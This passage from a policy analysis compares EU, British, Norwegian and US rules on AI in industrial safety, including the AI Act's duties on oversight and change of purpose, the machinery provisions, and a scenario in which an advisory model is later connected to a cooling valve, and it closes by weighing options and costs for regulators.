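Article 14 also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, spot unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it. The supplier must help them stay aware of automation bias. The oversight measures have to suit the risk, the degree of autonomy and the context of use. However, Article 14 sets no measure of success, such as the share of wrong outputs that operators must catch. A supplier could provide a clear display and a stop button without testing whether operators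 press the button in time.

Under Article 26, deployers have to:

- follow the supplier's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data they control suit the purpose;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a risk;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell workers before using it in the workplace.

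The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended several parts of the Act in July 2026 and weakened a separate article on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level.

### When the purpose changes

A supplier cannot assess a use it never intended, so Article 25 can transfer its duties to somebody else. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it:

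1. puts its own name on a high-risk system;
2. substantially modifies a high-risk system;
3. changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last case includes general-purpose AI. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, warns that a company can become a provider without developing anything, by using an off-the-shelf tool for a high-risk purpose. Such changes may be hard to recognise. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be difficult to determine.

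The original supplier normally has to help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this duty explicitly includes providing technical documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing. But the supplier has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. This gives suppliers of general tools a reason to put that restriction in every contract. A cautious customer would choose another product, but a careless one might go ahead with full legal responsibility and little information about the model.

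### What the Omnibus changed for machinery

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

It also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that companies use only for non-safety aspects of assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control does not count as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception matters in industry because a controller sold to save steam can overheat a reactor if it fails.

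The largest change is that the Omnibus moved machinery to a group of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Under the original Act, an AI safety component in a machine would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, comments that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

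The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, already has some rules on AI. If a safety function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an independent body must assess it. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the behaviour may develop after sale. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The manufacturer must also make the machine record data on its safety-related decisions.

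It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stays fixed after training. If the term covers only models that keep learning in service, few companies could justify using such systems anyway. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every change such a system might make is safe. A camera model that stays fixed after training may still face strict rules, because the Regulation also lists protective devices that detect people. The manufacturer can assess these devices itself if it follows official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Under the Commission's draft, an AI component can still be high-risk when the manufacturer chooses this route.

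For about 18 months, a machine with an AI safety component will have to meet the Machinery Regulation but not the additional AI requirements. Even after that, some parts of the AI Act may be missing. The European Commission must carry over the rules on human oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but the list does not include Article 25 on change of purpose or Article 26 on deployers.

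Other EU laws partly fill this gap by adding general duties to the categories. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. EU workplace law has since 1989 required employers to assess risks, including risks from the equipment they choose.

The classification guidelines are still uncertain. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 and, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, said it needed more time to provide legal certainty. The consultation on the draft ran from 19 May to 23 June, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early October. The draft also predates the Omnibus, so its account of which rules apply to machinery is out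 of date. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The case for general duties

The British approach leaves fewer gaps of this kind. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", whatever technology they use. HSE says companies must assess the risks of any AI use that affects workplace health and safety and put suitable controls in place, including against cyberattack.

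This duty already applies to the refuse lorry, regardless of whether the supplier calls the camera a safety device or whether the model keeps learning. The assessment can also include things no supplier knows, such as how tired the crew is at the end of a round and who cleans the lens. According to HSE, setting goals instead of methods leaves companies free to choose sensible measures and allows for new technology.

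The weakness is that a company has to recognise the risk before it can assess it. The law doesn't set a miss rate or a number of night-time trials for a small waste firm to aim for, and HSE may learn that the assessment was poor only after someone is hurt. Manufacturers have duties too, but the 1974 Act applies these to articles and substances for use at work, a description that fits a complete lorry better than software that a firm buys separately.

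HSE adds stricter rules where an accident could be very serious. Large chemical sites and offshore platforms must submit safety reports or safety cases, and some activities need HSE's consent. HSE also enforces product rules for workplace machinery, so British law is not purely case by case either.

HSE says it wants companies to manage AI risk like any other risk, rather than as something novel. Its programme for 2026/27 includes new guidance on how the law applies to AI, work on the government's review of product safety law, and an evaluation of pesticide sprayers that use AI to identify targets as they move. It also plans to consult on changes to accident reporting rules and to explore an innovation hub where industry can try new systems. The guidance may make the general duty easier to follow, but it will resemble a set of categories more closely as it becomes more exact.

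### ONR and Havtil

ONR assesses each proposal on its own evidence. Its Safety Assessment Principles tell inspectors what to expect from a good safety case, but do not list permitted AI uses. A site can therefore make a safety argument that nobody foresaw when the principles were written, as the companies in the sandbox did for waste sorting. This approach takes time because specialists on both sides have to work through each case. It is realistic for a small number of nuclear sites, but not for every warehouse that uses an AI camera.

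The Norwegian offshore regulator, Havtil, also sets goals and makes each company responsible for meeting them. Havtil's *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor* (2024) calls for an integrated approach to people, technology and organisation, and holds management ultimately responsible for the responsible use of AI. Of the regulators discussed here, Havtil comes closest to the view that risk depends on the whole work system. Its rules already require companies to know what each safety barrier is for and how well it must perform. If an AI component changes how a crew responds to a gas alarm, the company has to consider the effect on that barrier, even if the AI is not connected to the detector.

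### Graded approaches in North America

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses levels in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027. A level below the first covers plants or tasks without AI.

| NRC level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1. Insight | Helps with optimisation, guidance or office work that does not affect plant safety or control |
| 2. Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, which a person checks and carries out |
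| 3. Operation | Makes decisions and acts under human supervision |
| 4. Fully autonomous | Operates and adapts without relying on human supervision |

The NRC expects to look more closely at systems at higher levels. The levels reflect more than autonomy, because the difference between 1 and 2 is whether the output could affect safety. A model that drafts a purchasing plan and a model that suggests when to reduce reactor power both leave the decision to a person, but they belong at different levels. The scale could still mislead regulators who used it alone, because a more autonomous system is not always more dangerous.

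In September 2024, ONR and the nuclear regulators of Canada and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper considers autonomy together with the consequences of failure. It advises developers to build on existing nuclear engineering practice, and covers human factors, system design and management of the AI throughout its life. Its principles are not binding. In Britain, ONR's second sandbox and Adelard's framework followed.

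Outside the nuclear industry, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries issued the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The guidance advises companies to decide first whether AI is the right tool for the task, to keep people responsible for safety decisions, and to make sure the plant can fall back to a safe state. It also warns against letting language models make safety decisions in plants, a limit that is easier to check than a general duty to use AI responsibly.

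### A tool for advice is later wired to act

Suppose a company approves an anomaly-detection model that monitors a cooling system and advises the operators. After the model has worked well for two years, a control engineer connects its output to a cooling valve to save the operators work. The model, its code and the supplier's instructions stay the same.

In the EU, the legal effect of connecting an AI model to industrial equipment depends on the equipment. In a district heating plant, the connection may make the model a safety component of critical infrastructure. If so, the company has changed the model's purpose and becomes its provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. The same may happen through product law when the model is connected to a pressure vessel. The Commission's examples include AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. But many process plants are assembled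 on site under the company's own responsibility, and EU pressure equipment law does not cover that assembly as a whole. For a production machine, Article 25 does not apply directly, and the company has to check whether it has substantially modified the machine.

The model might also have been high-risk from the start, since detecting a dangerous condition can be a safety function. In that case, the new connection doesn't change its risk category, and the company becomes the provider only if the change counts as a substantial modification, for example because the supplier did not foresee it in the original assessment.

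A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could argue that connecting the model to a valve by cable changes what the model is used for but not its design, so the system remains exempt.

The main regimes divide the work as follows:

| Regime | Who has to notice | Who reassesses | What has to be reported |
|---|---|---|---|
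| EU AI Act | The company making the change | The company, if it has become the provider, and an independent body where product law requires one | Death or serious harm to health, serious damage, or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure |
| EU Machinery Regulation | The company making the change | The company, if it has substantially modified the machine | AI incident rules are still to come |
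| British workplace law (HSE) | The employer | The employer | Deaths, certain injuries and a list of dangerous occurrences |
| British nuclear licence (ONR) | The site, through its procedure for modifications | The site's reviewers, and ONR in significant cases | Incidents, under the site's reporting arrangements |
| Norwegian offshore rules (Havtil) | The company running the platform | The company, by updating its risk analysis | Serious injuries, and serious weakening of safety functions that threatens the installation |
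| US nuclear rules (NRC) | The plant | The plant, and the NRC if the change meets any of eight criteria | Significant events, and a summary of changes at least every two years |

In all six, the company has to notice the change itself. Companies are most likely to do so under the nuclear rules, because engineers have to classify a modification before they make it. For example, a US nuclear plant needs the NRC's approval if a change to the plant as described in its safety analysis would more than minimally increase the likelihood of certain malfunctions, or make a new type of accident possible. US chemical plants that hold large amounts of listed hazardous substances also need a written procedure for changes to technology and equipment, but they do not normally send the result to the regulator.

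In an ordinary British factory, the employer must review its risk assessment after a significant change. At a large chemical site, it must also review its safety report before a modification that could seriously affect major accident hazards, and inform the authorities. Both duties depend on the engineer telling the safety department about the connection, and they fail if the engineer treats it as a software setting and records it only with the IT team.

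A supplier's update might add a button labelled "apply recommendations automatically", which a shift supervisor then turns on. Because no one has touched the wiring, this may not trigger the plant's modification procedure. If operators start accepting every recommendation without checking, there is no technical change to trigger it. Only a duty to review assessments that may no longer be valid, such as the British or Norwegian one, clearly covers that gradual change in practice.

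The reporting rules may not reveal the problem either. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. If the model closes the valve by mistake and the trip stops the reactor safely, this is generally not a serious incident. British rules would usually not require a report, and Norway's would require one only if a safety function had been seriously weakened. The regulator would therefore learn little about the errors that show, before an accident, how the tool behaves when it is in control.

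### Options for regulators and their costs

A use-register rule would require each company to list its AI tools, with the purpose, the level of AI role and the person responsible for each. A company with 50 tools would need 200 hours a year to review each one for an hour every quarter. An engineer who connects a tool to a valve may not update the register, so it works better if the company automatically compares it with the accounts that can write to the control system. The comparison would reveal a tool that is listed as advisory but has permission to move a valve. Companies would also have to protect the register, because it would be valuable to an attacker.

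Change triggers are the types of change that require a company to reassess an AI tool. If they are too broad, they create work that adds little safety. Suppose a company makes 400 changes a year to its AI tools, and ten of them alter what a tool can do to the plant. Reviewing every change for eight hours takes 3,200 hours. Screening each change for ten minutes takes 67 hours. If the screening flags nine of the ten important changes and 40 harmless ones, reviewing those 49 takes another 392 hours. The company saves about 2,700 hours but misses one important change. A good trigger for these tools would be any new ability to act without a person's approval, whether it comes from a cable, a setting or an update.

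Regulators could also limit the AI's role directly by requiring advisory tools to receive plant data through a one-way connection, so that no software setting can give them control. This would have prevented the change of role instead of relying on someone to notice it. The equipment costs money, and the requirement would slow some useful improvements, such as letting a model adjust a valve within proven limits. A ban on AI control would go too far, since with hard limits and an alert operator, the reactor was no more dangerous under AI control than without AI. Regulators could keep AI control possible by letting a company remove the one-way connection if it justifies doing so.

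Operator trials before approval would test how reliably operators correct the AI, which Article 14 does not require companies to measure. To support the usual figure of 0.1 for the probability of operator failure, regulators could require 30 varied drills in which operators recognise and correct every wrong action by the AI. As with tests of a model, a crew that is good enough may still need a longer series to pass. Small companies may also have no simulator. Regulators could reasonably require such trials only where the company counts the operator as a safeguard, and require them again when the tool moves from advice to control. The Omnibus may make some trials easier, because it extends the AI Act's rules on real-world testing to AI in regulated products.

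The last option is to require reports of near misses as well as accidents. Suppose 1,000 plants use the same tool, each has one dangerous command every ten years, and one such command in a hundred injures someone. Injury reports would give the regulator about one case a year, while reports of dangerous commands that a trip or operator stopped would give it about 100, enough to notice if most of them followed a particular update. The reports should include the tool's version, its approved role and its actual role, or the regulator will not be able to tell a bad model from an unauthorised use. Investigating 100 events for 20 hours each would take 2,000 hours a year across the industry. Companies may hide near misses if they expect punishment, so the scheme would probably need some protection for those that report promptly. In Britain, HSE could consider this in its planned consultation on accident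 reporting.
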